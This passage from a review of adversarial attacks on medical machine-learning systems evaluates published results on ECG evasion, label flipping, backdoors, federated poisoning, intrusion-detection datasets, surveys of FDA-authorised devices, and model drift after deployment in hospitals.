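Jia and Liao (*SCAR*, 2025) measured how well the attack still works after the transfer. They also computed a single pattern for all patients, so the attacker wouldn't need to know a patient's trace in advance. They argue that a universal pattern can't work within the usual limit of about 10 microvolts, because heartbeats vary too much between people. They therefore allowed 100 to 200 microvolts, up to a fifth of the roughly one-millivolt heart signal, and restricted the pattern to slow, smooth changes.

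| Model under attack | Test data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The network used to compute the pattern | Same dataset | 82.46% |
| A residual network | Same dataset | 58.09% |
| A hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers | Same dataset | 30.95% |
| A convolutional network | CPSC2018 | 29.20% |
| A convolutional network | Chapman-Shaoxing | 35.38% |

An attacker whose model differs from the target, or whose data come from different hospitals, might succeed about a third of the time. On the hybrid network, an older method followed by filtering did slightly better, at 34.78%. When Jia and Liao computed the pattern from the noisier Chapman-Shaoxing recordings and applied it to CPSC2018, it succeeded only 8.41% of the time. A one-third success rate is still high for mass disruption, but it would be poor for someone trying to harm a particular patient.

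The 82% figure also needs careful interpretation. In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the network diagnosed a heart attack because the pattern had raised the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after the main spike. A raised ST segment is a classic sign of a heart attack. Jia and Liao hadn't aimed for any particular diagnosis, and they think raising the ST segment was the easiest way to change the network's answer within their limits on the pattern. In these cases, the network interpreted a forged trace more or less correctly, much as the glucose models discussed earlier forecast high values when they received high readings. This is stronger evidence that the trace needs protection than that neural networks have a distinctive flaw. Jia and Liao write that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but they report no scored reading test like those in the two earlier studies.

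Training on altered examples makes networks harder to mislead, but Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, call the computation it requires prohibitive. It also sometimes makes networks less accurate on ordinary traces.

There is less research on attacks that use hospital records. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review that also includes new experiments, describes one group that attacked a recurrent network to find which fields of a patient's record were easiest to exploit. Such records mix different kinds of data, which limits what an attacker can change. For example, a patient's blood pressure can change during a stay in intensive care, but their height shouldn't.

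### Changing the labels a model learns from

An evasion attack has to alter each reading, whereas poisoning does lasting damage to the model's parameters. The simplest kind of poisoning is label flipping, such as marking patients who died as survivors. Harbi, Medani and colleagues (2024) note in *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* that it suits an attacker who can change the labels on existing records but can't add new ones.

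Random flipping does less to a model's yes-or-no answers than one might expect. Suppose a patient's true risk of dying is $\pi$ and the attacker flips a random fraction $p$ of all the labels. A model that learns the corrupted records perfectly will predict

$$\pi' = (1-p)\,\pi + p\,(1-\pi) = p + (1-2p)\,\pi$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true risk of 60% appears as 58% in the data, and a true risk of 4% appears as 13.2%. Every patient's risk stays on the same side of 50% as long as the fraction of labels flipped, $p$, is below one half, so a model that predicts death whenever the risk exceeds 50% makes the same predictions.

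However, the predicted probabilities are badly wrong, and wards rely on them. If a ward sends help when the predicted risk reaches 15%, the corrupted model will trigger that help for anyone whose true risk is at least 6.25%. Flipping labels in only one direction is worse. If the attacker relabels 40% of the deaths as survivals, every predicted risk falls by 40%, so a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a prediction of 12% and the ward sends no help.

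Chang and colleagues tested random flipping on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The models used 17 measurements from the first 48 hours to predict whether each patient would die. The table shows accuracy for four of the six model types they tried.

| Labels flipped | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 91.2% |
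| 10% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 62.8% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 19.1% | 48.2% | 42.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that most models are quite robust to this attack and that an attacker is unlikely to corrupt half of a real dataset. The decision tree's performance drops early, probably because a tree can fit individual records closely, including false ones.

The first column is suspect. The support vector machine scored 88.5% with clean labels and 11.5% with half of them flipped, which add up to exactly 100%. If 11.5% of the patients died, a model that predicted survival for everyone with clean labels and death for everyone with flipped labels would produce those figures. In that case, the "robust" model missed every death even with clean labels. Accuracy doesn't show this when one outcome is rare, and it doesn't show distorted probabilities either, so the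 experiment probably understates what label flipping would do to a deterioration score. An AUROC and a calibration slope would have shown more.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training records and gives them all the same false label. The model learns the real task but also learns to associate the trigger with that label. It still performs normally on records without the trigger, so a routine accuracy check won't reveal the problem.

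Chang and colleagues planted a backdoor in the 13-layer network that the Han group had attacked, using the same recordings. Their trigger was a wave lasting 2% of the recording, or 0.6 seconds in a 30-second trace, and the false label was atrial fibrillation.

Corrupting 5% of the training recordings, a few hundred traces, caused the model to classify 97.67% of recordings with the trigger as atrial fibrillation. Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% corrupted, the backdoor didn't work. The threshold probably depends on the trigger's size and length, since a longer trigger worked better. The paper shows an example that looks normal but reports no check by clinicians.

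They also planted a backdoor in the intensive-care models by adding small random changes to measurements that can vary, such as blood pressure. In logistic regression, the backdoor worked 94.05% of the time with 1% of the records corrupted. That figure is hard to interpret because the model predicted survival for most patients anyway. If survival was the false label, many of the successes would have happened without a trigger.

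A backdoor attack requires more access than label flipping, because the attacker must first alter the training data and later insert the trigger into the reading of the patient they want misdiagnosed. Chang and colleagues assume the attacker can do both, for example through a virus in the hospital's data storage. An attacker who can already alter a live reading could often use false data injection instead, without poisoning the training data. The advantage of a backdoor is that the same tiny pattern works on any patient and requires no calculation at the time of the attack.

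### Models that hospitals train together

In federated learning, hospitals or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A server averages them:

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta\theta_k$$

Here $\Delta\theta_k$ is the change from client $k$ and $w_k$ is usually its share of all the records. Keeping the records with the clients protects patients' privacy, but the server never sees the data and can't check the labels. A malicious client can flip labels or plant triggers in its own records. It can also corrupt the update directly, for example by reversing its direction or enlarging it. If a client with a weight of 0.1 multiplies its change by ten, its full original change is added to the average, as if its weight were 1.

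Averaging clients' updates should dilute the effect of a client's poisoned data if that client does not also enlarge its update. Chang and colleagues repeated their ECG backdoor attack with 100 clients, with 20 chosen at random for each of 100 rounds. The third column below is the product of the first two, assuming that clients hold equal amounts of data.

| Malicious clients | Records each one corrupts | Share of all records | Triggered ECGs given the false label | Accuracy on clean ECGs |
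|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | – | 70.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 22.8% | 63.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 17.0% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 71.0% | 61.0% |

Corrupting 5% of the records gave the attacker a 97.67% success rate when one organisation trained the model, but only 17.0% in the federated version. Even with 20% of all records corrupted, the federated attack succeeded less often than the single-organisation one. Dilution probably explains much of the gap, although the federated model was also worse at its ordinary task. Clean accuracy varied by several points between settings. In two poisoned settings not shown in the table, it was slightly higher than with no attack (71.1% and 70.6%), so the small drops elsewhere are weak evidence that poisoning lowers clean accuracy.

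Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, cite research in which the number of malicious clients mattered more than how heavily each one poisoned its data. The results in this table suggest the opposite. Quadrupling the share of corrupted data at each client nearly tripled the attack's success rate, while going from 20% to 50% malicious clients raised it from 60.3% to 71.0% at the heavier level of poisoning and didn't raise it at the lighter level. Alruwaili and Moulahi's own experiments test a defence on breast-cancer data and don't show which factor matters more for sensor data.

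Other evidence on dilution is mixed. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites one group that found label flipping largely ineffective because averaging diluted it, and others who reported a 25% drop in accuracy. In *Secure yet fragile*, backdoors in federated models that classify medical images had success rates of 99.93% to 100% on some datasets with plain averaging, far above the ECG figures.

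Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested label flipping on a heartbeat classifier trained with split federated learning. In this method, a device trains only the first layers of the network and a server trains the rest, so a wearable with little computing power can take part. The malicious clients had no information about the network and changed only labels. Some attacks replaced one chosen label, some flipped labels at random, and some swapped a label for its opposite, such as "disease" for "no disease". Random flips and swaps to the opposite label did more damage than attacks on one chosen label.

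The attackers in Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's study mostly tried to ruin the model's accuracy, which a hospital would notice as soon as it tested the model on trusted records. A backdoor that lowers accuracy on clean records from 70% to 66% is much harder to find.

The attacker's share of the records for one condition may matter most. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of federated training on ordinary images, malicious clients relabelled circles as doughnuts. When they made up half of the clients and held 50.1% of the data, the attack had almost no effect. In another set-up, only three clients were malicious, but they happened to hold 64.3% of the circles, and the model mislabelled 12.6% of test circles. Heart data are often uneven in the same way. If most recordings of a rare arrhythmia come from one specialist clinic, an intruder there could harm detection of that arrhythmia more than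 intruders at several general hospitals could, with little change in overall accuracy.

### Which devices an attacker can poison

Every poisoning result above assumes that someone retrains the model on data the attacker can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks on industrial systems, expresses the same reservation about those attacks. One attack it describes cut accuracy from 99.8% to 63.5%, but the attacker had direct access to a central dataset.

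If a hospital regularly retrains a deterioration score on its own records, an intruder who can edit those records can change both the readings and the labels. An attacker has less control when a company retrains an ECG classifier on its customers' recordings and its own technicians label them. Somebody who controls a patch can then send in strange traces but can't choose their labels. Devices that take part in federated training are the most exposed, because each client supplies both the readings and the labels. Poisoning a model that adapts to one wearer harms only that person.

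A locked model can't learn from false readings in use, but it can still carry a backdoor planted before release, which will last until the manufacturer replaces the model. Evasion also works on a locked model, and a pattern that works once will keep working because the model doesn't change. False readings can still poison the next version if the manufacturer trains it on data from the field.

Parts of the system around a locked model may also keep adapting. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) attacked an ECG monitor with a frozen classifier. The monitor used conformal prediction, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a list of every plausible label. A label goes on the list if one minus its probability is no higher than the threshold for that type of beat. When a doctor's verified diagnosis arrives, the threshold for the diagnosed type rises by 0.072 if the list omitted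 that type and falls by 0.008 if the list included it.

On one public database, the list recovered at least 70% of the ventricular beats (abnormal beats that start in the heart's lower chambers) that the classifier had missed. But its thresholds depend on the order in which diagnoses arrive. The attacker reorders the beats just before the target and leaves every trace, label and probability unchanged. In one recording, the classifier gave a true ventricular beat a probability of about 9%, so its score was 0.906. In the normal order, the threshold was 0.959, which kept the beat on the list. Reordering lowered the threshold to 0.880, which removed it. The difference of 0.079 is close to the 0.072 by which the threshold rises after one missed beat, so delaying the news of one missed beat may have been nearly enough to cause this drop.

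On recordings not used to design the attack, Vashagh and Vashagh hid four of six target beats with one classifier and six of ten with another. Random reordering hid 4.4% and 12.0%, respectively. On a second database, they hid five of 15 with each classifier. These samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for the four out of six is 30% to 90%. When they halved the distance a beat could move, only one of the six attacks succeeded.

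The set-up also makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. The search picks the best order after examining all 16 or 24 earlier beats and the target, so a live attacker would need to hold back transmissions or predict what was coming. The attack also relies on verified diagnoses arriving two or four beats later, within seconds, and no cardiologist reviews a live trace that quickly. If the diagnoses came back the next day, reordering the last 24 beats wouldn't affect the current one, and the attacker would have to reorder the returning diagnoses instead.

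## Surveys of the research literature and of authorised devices

Each experiment described so far tested a few models or devices. Literature reviews gather many such experiments, and surveys of authorised devices look for similar weaknesses in products already on the market.

### How reviewers chose their papers

Harbi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2020 to 2024 on adversarial machine learning in the Internet of Things. They selected 65 and read 16 of them closely. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* included 50 experimental studies and favoured journal articles over conference papers. *A systematic review of security and privacy issues* (Hameed, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) covered an earlier decade and examined how machine learning could protect medical devices. *A dataset-centric review of IoT and IIoT intrusion detection* (Reddy and Kumar,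 2026) examined the data that researchers use to train and test attack detectors.

| Review | Subject | Search results | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hameed and colleagues | Machine learning for IoMT security, 2010–2020 | 28,155, with duplicates | 43 analysed closely |
| Harbi and colleagues | Attacks on machine learning in IoT security | 65 after a first selection | 16 |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* | Attacks on machine learning in industry | 5,198 | 50 |
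| Reddy and Kumar | Intrusion-detection datasets | 202 | 91 |
| Aziz and colleagues | AI diagnosis in the IoMT | Not recorded | 260 |

The search totals are a poor measure of how much research exists. When Hameed and colleagues searched for machine learning, the medical Internet of Things and security, SpringerLink returned 3,431 results and Web of Science returned 33.

Aziz and colleagues searched the Scopus database until 14 August 2026. They chose papers to cover every step from sensor to diagnosis, and state that they can't reconstruct how many they screened. They left out preprints, which probably excluded much recent security research, because researchers in that field often post papers before peer review. Their rules for judging evidence are stricter than those of most reviews. For example, they don't count a result as clinical evidence merely because the dataset has a clinical name.

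### Mostly network traffic

Twelve of the 16 studies that Harbi and colleagues included concern intrusion detection, in which a model labels network traffic as normal or malicious. The model usually uses statistics about a flow (a series of packets between two machines), such as the number of packets, their total size and the gaps between them. Two of the other four studies concern malware on Android phones, one concerns stored photographs, and one concerns the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to block bots. As the review describes them, none of the 16 studies used patients' readings.

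An intrusion detector can catch someone breaking into a hospital network but may be unable to detect a false reading, because a message that reports 160 mg/dL can have the same length and timing as one that reports 110. Radio interference with a sensor may not alter the traffic.

Ten of the 16 studies used the fast gradient sign method or a variant of it, probably more because it needs only one gradient calculation than because real attackers prefer it. The method can also produce impossible traffic statistics. For example, a flow of 10 packets and 1,000 bytes has an average packet size of 100 bytes. If the method shifts each statistic separately, it might produce 10.3 packets, 980 bytes and an average of 104 bytes. No sequence of packets has those properties, so fooling a detector with them doesn't prove that an intruder could. Vitorino and colleagues, whose work the review includes, designed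 an attack that keeps the altered values consistent with each other.

Another study in the review, by Qiu and colleagues, tested a more realistic attacker who didn't know the parameters of Kitsune, a published intrusion detector. The researchers trained a copy of the detector on a small amount of data, found which traffic features mattered most and altered them. Both false alarms and missed attacks rose significantly on two datasets. The attacker still needed a device on the same network that could alter traffic.

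In one study covered by the industrial review, attacks cut the accuracy of software that analyses a company's security logs from 95–99% to 30–40%. In another, the detection rate of a rule-based detector fell from 100% to 0%. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks because the systems, data and attackers all differed. Few of the 50 studies tested anything in a real industrial environment, and only one reported a physical timing measurement, in an experiment that manipulated a motor's speed between 100 and 280 revolutions per minute.

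Medical readings appear more often in the older review by Hameed and colleagues, which tabulates 16 studies on detecting anomalies or attacks in medical sensors and devices. Four used the MIMIC intensive-care data, and two built a testbed with a syringe pump or an insulin delivery system. The reviewers still concluded that the test environments and data "barely represent IoMT system". They also found that most studies ignored memory and power use, which matter for a detector running on a battery-powered sensor.

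### When a device's traffic changes

An intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looked like when its developers collected the training data. Suppose a software update makes a bedside pump report to a hospital server every minute instead of every five minutes, and also contact a new cloud address. An infected pump might also send more messages and contact an unfamiliar address. A change of use can also change a device's traffic, for example if a hospital lends a monitor to a patient who connects it to a home router.

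In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) measured such changes over two years. In a laboratory, they recorded encrypted web traffic from 21 types of consumer device, including smart speakers, cameras and plugs. The only health-related product was a Withings smart scale. Their model used 22 statistics, such as packet counts and timing, to identify which type of device had sent each flow. Network operators use models like this to find vulnerable equipment.

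The model was trained on traffic from October to December 2021 and never updated. On held-out flows from the same three months, its macro F1 was 0.974 out of a possible 1. For each device type, this measure combines the share of that type's flows that the model identifies with the share of the model's labels for that type that are correct, then averages the results across types. The score on later traffic began to fall around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in the second half of 2023.

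Results varied widely between devices around this average. The model still recognised six types, including the Philips Hue Bridge, about as well as before. For 11 types, including the Google Nest Mini, it got steadily worse. For others, such as a JVCKENWOOD hub, its performance fell and then recovered. Azizi and colleagues attribute such changes to firmware updates, other software changes and changes in the operating environment. These devices stayed in one laboratory, so patients who move house, change phones or stop wearing a sensor would probably add more variation.

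The study also shows why a high validation score can mislead. Azizi and colleagues split the 2021 flows at random, so the training and validation sets came from the same weeks. The validation score is a fair test of whether the model learned the traffic of late 2021, but it does not measure performance on 2022 traffic.

Retraining on newly labelled traffic restored performance. The researchers found that a drift detector was good at deciding how much traffic to label but poor at choosing which flows. It kept selecting the same kinds of change and overlooked others, so flows chosen at random made better training data. Random selection might also improve security, because the malware experiment described earlier showed that an attacker can exploit a rule that retrains on the data that has drifted most.

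A model can also be retrained on data from an attack by mistake. *A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things* (2024) lists security breaches among the causes of concept drift, alongside wear and equipment failure, and recommends models that adapt continually to new data. The adaptation dilemma described earlier applies to these models too.

The evidence on traffic drift comes from a model that identifies devices, not one that detects attacks. Because both kinds of model use similar statistics, an intrusion detector should have the same problem, but the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

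### Flaws in the common datasets

Most researchers don't have two years of network traffic, so they use public datasets from staged attacks on test networks. Reddy and Kumar argue that high scores on these datasets often reflect how easy the data are. One study they cite reached 99.80% accuracy with a decision tree on the IoTID20 dataset.

*IoTGeM* (2024) gives a reason to distrust that figure. The researchers compared IoTID20 with the raw recordings its creators used. The recordings contain ten kinds of attack, but the dataset has only eight, and for many attacks it has far more records than the researchers could extract from the recordings. They suspect that the creators made errors when turning the raw traffic into statistics, and that they may have given a whole file one attack label when it held several kinds of attack. The files also contain harmless packets.

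*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that two other widely used datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, contain labelling errors and unrealistically place attacks and normal traffic in separate time periods. If every attack happens on a Tuesday afternoon, a model can do well by learning what else was different about that afternoon, which researchers call shortcut learning. Aziz and colleagues warn that a diagnostic model can similarly learn to recognise the sensor or the hospital instead of the disease.

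Imbalanced data is another problem. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) audited a benchmark of 3,617,388 flows, of which 741,907 were attacks. The table shows how unevenly the attacks are spread.

| Attack type | Attack flows | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (flooding a target) | 593,576 | 80.0% |
| Address spoofing | 61,042 | 8.2% |
| Network scanning | 51,155 | 6.9% |
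| Database injection | 33,814 | 4.6% |
| Hidden signalling through web-address lookups | 1,611 | 0.2% |
| False messages in MQTT, a protocol for small devices | 486 | 0.07% |
| Password guessing | 223 | 0.03% |

A detector that missed every attack in the last three rows would misclassify 2,320 flows and could still have an accuracy of 99.94%. For a connected medical device, false messages may matter much more than floods, because they replace readings rather than block them. Judging a detector for this purpose therefore requires the detection rate for each attack and the number of false alarms.

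Reddy and Kumar ranked the datasets by rating each from 1 to 5 on criteria such as realistic traffic and variety of devices. Edge-IIoTSet scored highest, with 89 out of 100, followed by ToN-IoT with 86. NSL-KDD, an older but still popular dataset of general network traffic, scored 52. The scores depend on the reviewers' own ratings and weights, and a high-scoring dataset can still have faults. According to the NetFlow review, the timing of ToN-IoT's different data sources is hard to align, and the dataset is difficult to compare with others.

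### Failure on a second dataset

Testing a model on a dataset from a different network exposes some of these problems. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 95.08% accuracy when trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% when trained and tested on ToN-IoT. Performance dropped sharply when the model was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

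Similar failures are common. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) summarises several studies in which detectors, including some trained without attack labels, performed much worse on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. More recent studies found the same drop in performance on industrial networks.

*Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) trained a neural network on CICIoT2023, which covers ordinary connected devices and 15 categories of attack, then tested it without retraining on IoMT-TrafficData, a medical dataset. Accuracy dropped noticeably. The researchers attribute this to differences in packet counts, the balance of bytes sent and received, and the amount of data in each message. The medical dataset had only two labels, attack and normal, so they had to convert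 the network's output with a threshold, which may explain part of the drop.

A hospital has little reason to expect that a detector with 99% accuracy on a public dataset will reach 99% on its own network. If accuracy is lower on a second dataset, the cause may be a flaw in the data, a flaw in the model or a real difference between the networks, and the accuracy figure alone can't show which.

### Fifteen authorised devices

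Elnawawy and colleagues looked for weaknesses in 20 devices, which they picked by hand from the 521 machine-learning-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by October 2022. They wanted at least one from each medical specialty, a mix of home and hospital products, and equal numbers of software-only and hardware-based devices. Thirteen of the 15 specialties had a device with enough public information. Mitra and colleagues, from the same group, later published a similar table of 15 devices, 12 of which were among the 20.

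To identify each device's algorithm, the researchers read the summary its manufacturer had submitted to the FDA, then the manufacturer's website. If neither named the algorithm, they looked for a published model that did the same job. For example, they assumed that GI Genius, which looks for lesions in endoscopy video, uses a convolutional neural network (a type often used for images) because a published network of that type performs the task well. They then searched for a known attack on the device's type of algorithm. They also listed the sensors, phones and networks the device works with, and searched research papers and public vulnerability databases for a weakness that could let someone read or alter the data. They made their own estimate of the worst harm a wrong output could cause, based on what the device does.

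Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of the 15 devices open to false data injection. These appear to be the 11 for which their table cites a specific recorded weakness. For the other four, the table lists only a type of connection, such as Bluetooth or the internet. Some of the 11 share a weakness. Two products for examining the retina share one possible path, through an old Windows computer sold with a compatible camera, and two diabetes products share another, through the Android operating system.

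At least seven of the 15 algorithms are marked as guesses. Comparing the two tables shows that some of the unmarked identifications are also uncertain.

| Device | Algorithm in the 2024 table | Algorithm in the 2025 table |
|---|---|---|
| d-Nav (insulin dosing) | Neural networks | Reinforcement learning |
| WellDoc BlueStar (diabetes management) | Convolutional neural network | Boosted decision trees (a guess) |
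| One Drop (diabetes management) | Simple neural network | Recurrent neural network (a guess) |
| BrainScope TBI (brain injury) | Neural networks | Logistic regression |

Some manufacturers may have changed their algorithms, but the researchers more likely revised their identifications. The type of algorithm matters because many attacks need a gradient, and a decision tree doesn't have a useful one. Its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps.

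Some of the matches are also loose. In the 2024 table, the known attack listed for BlueStar, an app that processes numbers, comes from a paper about recognising diabetic eye disease. Part of the evidence against the infrared cameras used with a spinal-surgery system comes from a study of self-driving cars. None of these studies tested infrared light on the surgical system, though it may well disturb both kinds of camera.

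Whether a device counts as vulnerable also depends on which parts the researchers include. In 2024, they found no known weaknesses in the sensors compatible with d-Nav. In 2025, they listed d-Nav as vulnerable because of weaknesses in the phone's operating system.

Elnawawy and colleagues write that a known attack on a type of algorithm doesn't establish that a particular device is vulnerable. Their glucose experiment on a published model has the same limit. Mitra and colleagues have since automated parts of the search. One of their tools found relevant published attacks for four of the five devices they tried it on. Another uses a language model to describe how an intruder might exploit a known weakness to harm a patient. It doesn't account for the device's safeguards, so an analyst has to discard the scenarios that the manufacturer has already prevented.

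### Security in the public summaries

The same group read the public summaries of authorised devices for signs that manufacturers had assessed security risks. In the 2024 paper, over 80% of manufacturers either gave no information about an assessment or used a method the researchers considered inadequate. Another 5% used proprietary methods that outsiders couldn't judge. The remaining 12% used established methods, but the researchers thought these were insufficient too, because they don't trace how a weakness in one connected part affects the model's output.

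By April 2025, the first figure had fallen to just over 65% of devices. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security risk assessment, but recent ones increasingly do. The fall may therefore be due as much to changes in what manufacturers choose to report as to changes in their practices.

The 65% includes both manufacturers that described a method the researchers judged inadequate and manufacturers that described none. A missing description is weak evidence that the manufacturer did no assessment, because the public summary contains only the part of the submission that the FDA can release. Aziz and colleagues sensibly treated "not reported" as uncertainty in their own review. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that many manufacturers "do not perform any security evaluation", which the summaries can't support.

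A summary that describes an assessment can reveal more than one that omits it. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, considered malware, loss of service and data tampering, but according to Elnawawy and colleagues it didn't assess the camera that supplies the photographs. Because this gap is specific, the manufacturer can close it or explain why it doesn't matter.

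### From counts to risk

For a patient to be harmed through one of these paths, several things have to happen:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{exposed}) \times P(\text{false data accepted} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{accepted})$$

A recorded weakness in compatible equipment shows only that some patients could be exposed to attack. Suppose a diabetes app works with ten glucose meters, one of which has a known weakness. A survey would list the app as open to attack, but if a tenth of its users have that meter and a quarter of those haven't installed the fix, only 2.5% of users are exposed. None of the surveys estimates how often anyone attacks these users.

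Counting paths also makes products that work with more devices look worse. If each meter has a 5% chance of a known weakness, an app that works with one meter has a 5% chance of being listed, and an app that works with ten has a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). A patient who uses only one meter faces the same risk with either app. DreaMed's diabetes app, for instance, works with every authorised finger-prick meter and nine models of CGM.

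The share of devices judged vulnerable is also uncertain. If the 15 devices had been a random sample, finding 11 vulnerable would be compatible with a true share of about 48% to 89%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose devices with enough public information to study. The count could also be too low, because vulnerability databases contain only weaknesses that someone has looked for and reported, and Elnawawy and colleagues didn't try to list every weakness. The four unflagged devices may have had less scrutiny.

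Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products from 117 vendors. Most were in health IT software, not in the devices that take readings. Attack code was publicly available for 160 of the 993, which makes those more urgent to fix.

Counts of papers measure research activity. The fast gradient sign method is the most common attack because it is easy to run, and network traffic is the most common data because public datasets exist. Researchers are also more likely to publish an attack that worked, so the share of successful attacks in a review is not the chance that the next attack will succeed.

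Both kinds of count are still useful for deciding what to test. The reviews found few experiments on medical readings and very few on working equipment. The device surveys give manufacturers a list of sensors, phones and links to check. A manufacturer knows which algorithm its product uses, so it can connect the real model to a compatible sensor and test the suspected path on a bench, as Bird and colleagues did with a marketed CGM and open-source dosing software.

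## How models and sensors change after deployment

A bench test measures how a device performs on the day of the test, but hospitals and patients then use it for years while the sensors, software, staff and patients change. The most detailed recent evidence of how these changes affect a fixed model comes from hospital software.

### Four hospital models left unchanged

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four prediction models for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. One estimated the risk that an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours, and another the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A third supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and a fourth used CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. The intensive care model made 1.24 million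 predictions for about 105,000 patients.

In the table, each cell gives the value before launch, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
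| Scan-based risk | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In the first six months, the deterioration model ranked patients almost as well as before, but its calibration slope had already dropped below 1 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.94). The sepsis model changed in the same way. The scan-based model lost more of its ranking ability than any other model but kept the best calibration slope, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have been slow to notice the problem.

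Suggested thresholds for review would have missed some of this. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes a review when AUROC drops by more than 5% or the calibration slope is off by more than 20%. None of the four models would have met either condition in its first six months. Later, the deterioration model would have met only the slope condition, because its AUROC had dropped by 4.9%. The scan-based model would have met only the AUROC condition, and the diagnostic model neither.

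### Same ranking, wrong alarms

In the earlier example, doubled risks produced extra alarms, but a model can also start missing patients while still ranking them in the same order. In a hypothetical ward, the model treats frequent checks by nurses as a sign of risk. A year after launch, nurses begin checking the sickest patients more often and everyone else less often. The patients are no sicker or healthier than before, but the model now gives higher risks to the sickest and lower risks to the rest, so it can miss some patients in the second group.

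| Group | Patients | True risk | Prediction at launch | Prediction a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 800 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Unwell | 150 | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Very ill | 50 | 48% | 48% | 60% |

The order of the groups hasn't changed, so the AUROC is 0.73 in both years. But if the alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 15%, it sounds for 200 patients at launch, 48 of whom deteriorate. A year later it sounds for only the 50 very ill patients, 24 of whom deteriorate. Eighty patients on the ward deteriorate in each year, so the number the alarm misses rises from 32 to 56.

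The calibration slope does pick up the change. Analysts estimate it by fitting a line between predicted risk $\hat p$ and observed risk $p$, both converted to log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

Here $b$ is the slope and $a$ is the intercept. A perfectly calibrated model has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. On the invented ward, $b$ falls to about 0.7.

Kopanitsa's deterioration model ended with a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 2% meant a real risk of about 4%, and a predicted risk of 60% meant about 48%. Predictions near 20% would have been roughly right, so the harm would depend on where the ward set its alarm threshold. But analysts often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope held at 1, and an intercept of −0.36 would then mean the model overstated risk on average. The paper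 doesn't specify the method or report how many alarms sounded. Its figures are good evidence that the risk estimates went wrong, but they can't show whether staff received too many alarms or too few.

### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. Missing inputs had the strongest link to it in the deterioration and sepsis models. In the deterioration model, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a calibration slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding drop was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, the latter compatible with no link. Across the four models, measures of missing, late and unavailable data explained 21–28% of the variation in slope, depending on which model Kopanitsa left out. Measures of the patient population explained 5–7%.

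Missing inputs were not random in the deterioration and sepsis models. The inputs most often absent were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A model trained on complete records must then make predictions without the newest information, which is often the most important. Hospitals can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting days or weeks for outcomes.

These are associations, and a third change, such as a new records system, could have caused both the gaps and the loss of calibration. Each model had only about two dozen monthly observations, so the reported intervals look surprisingly narrow. All four models ran in one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so others cannot compare them with the same products elsewhere.

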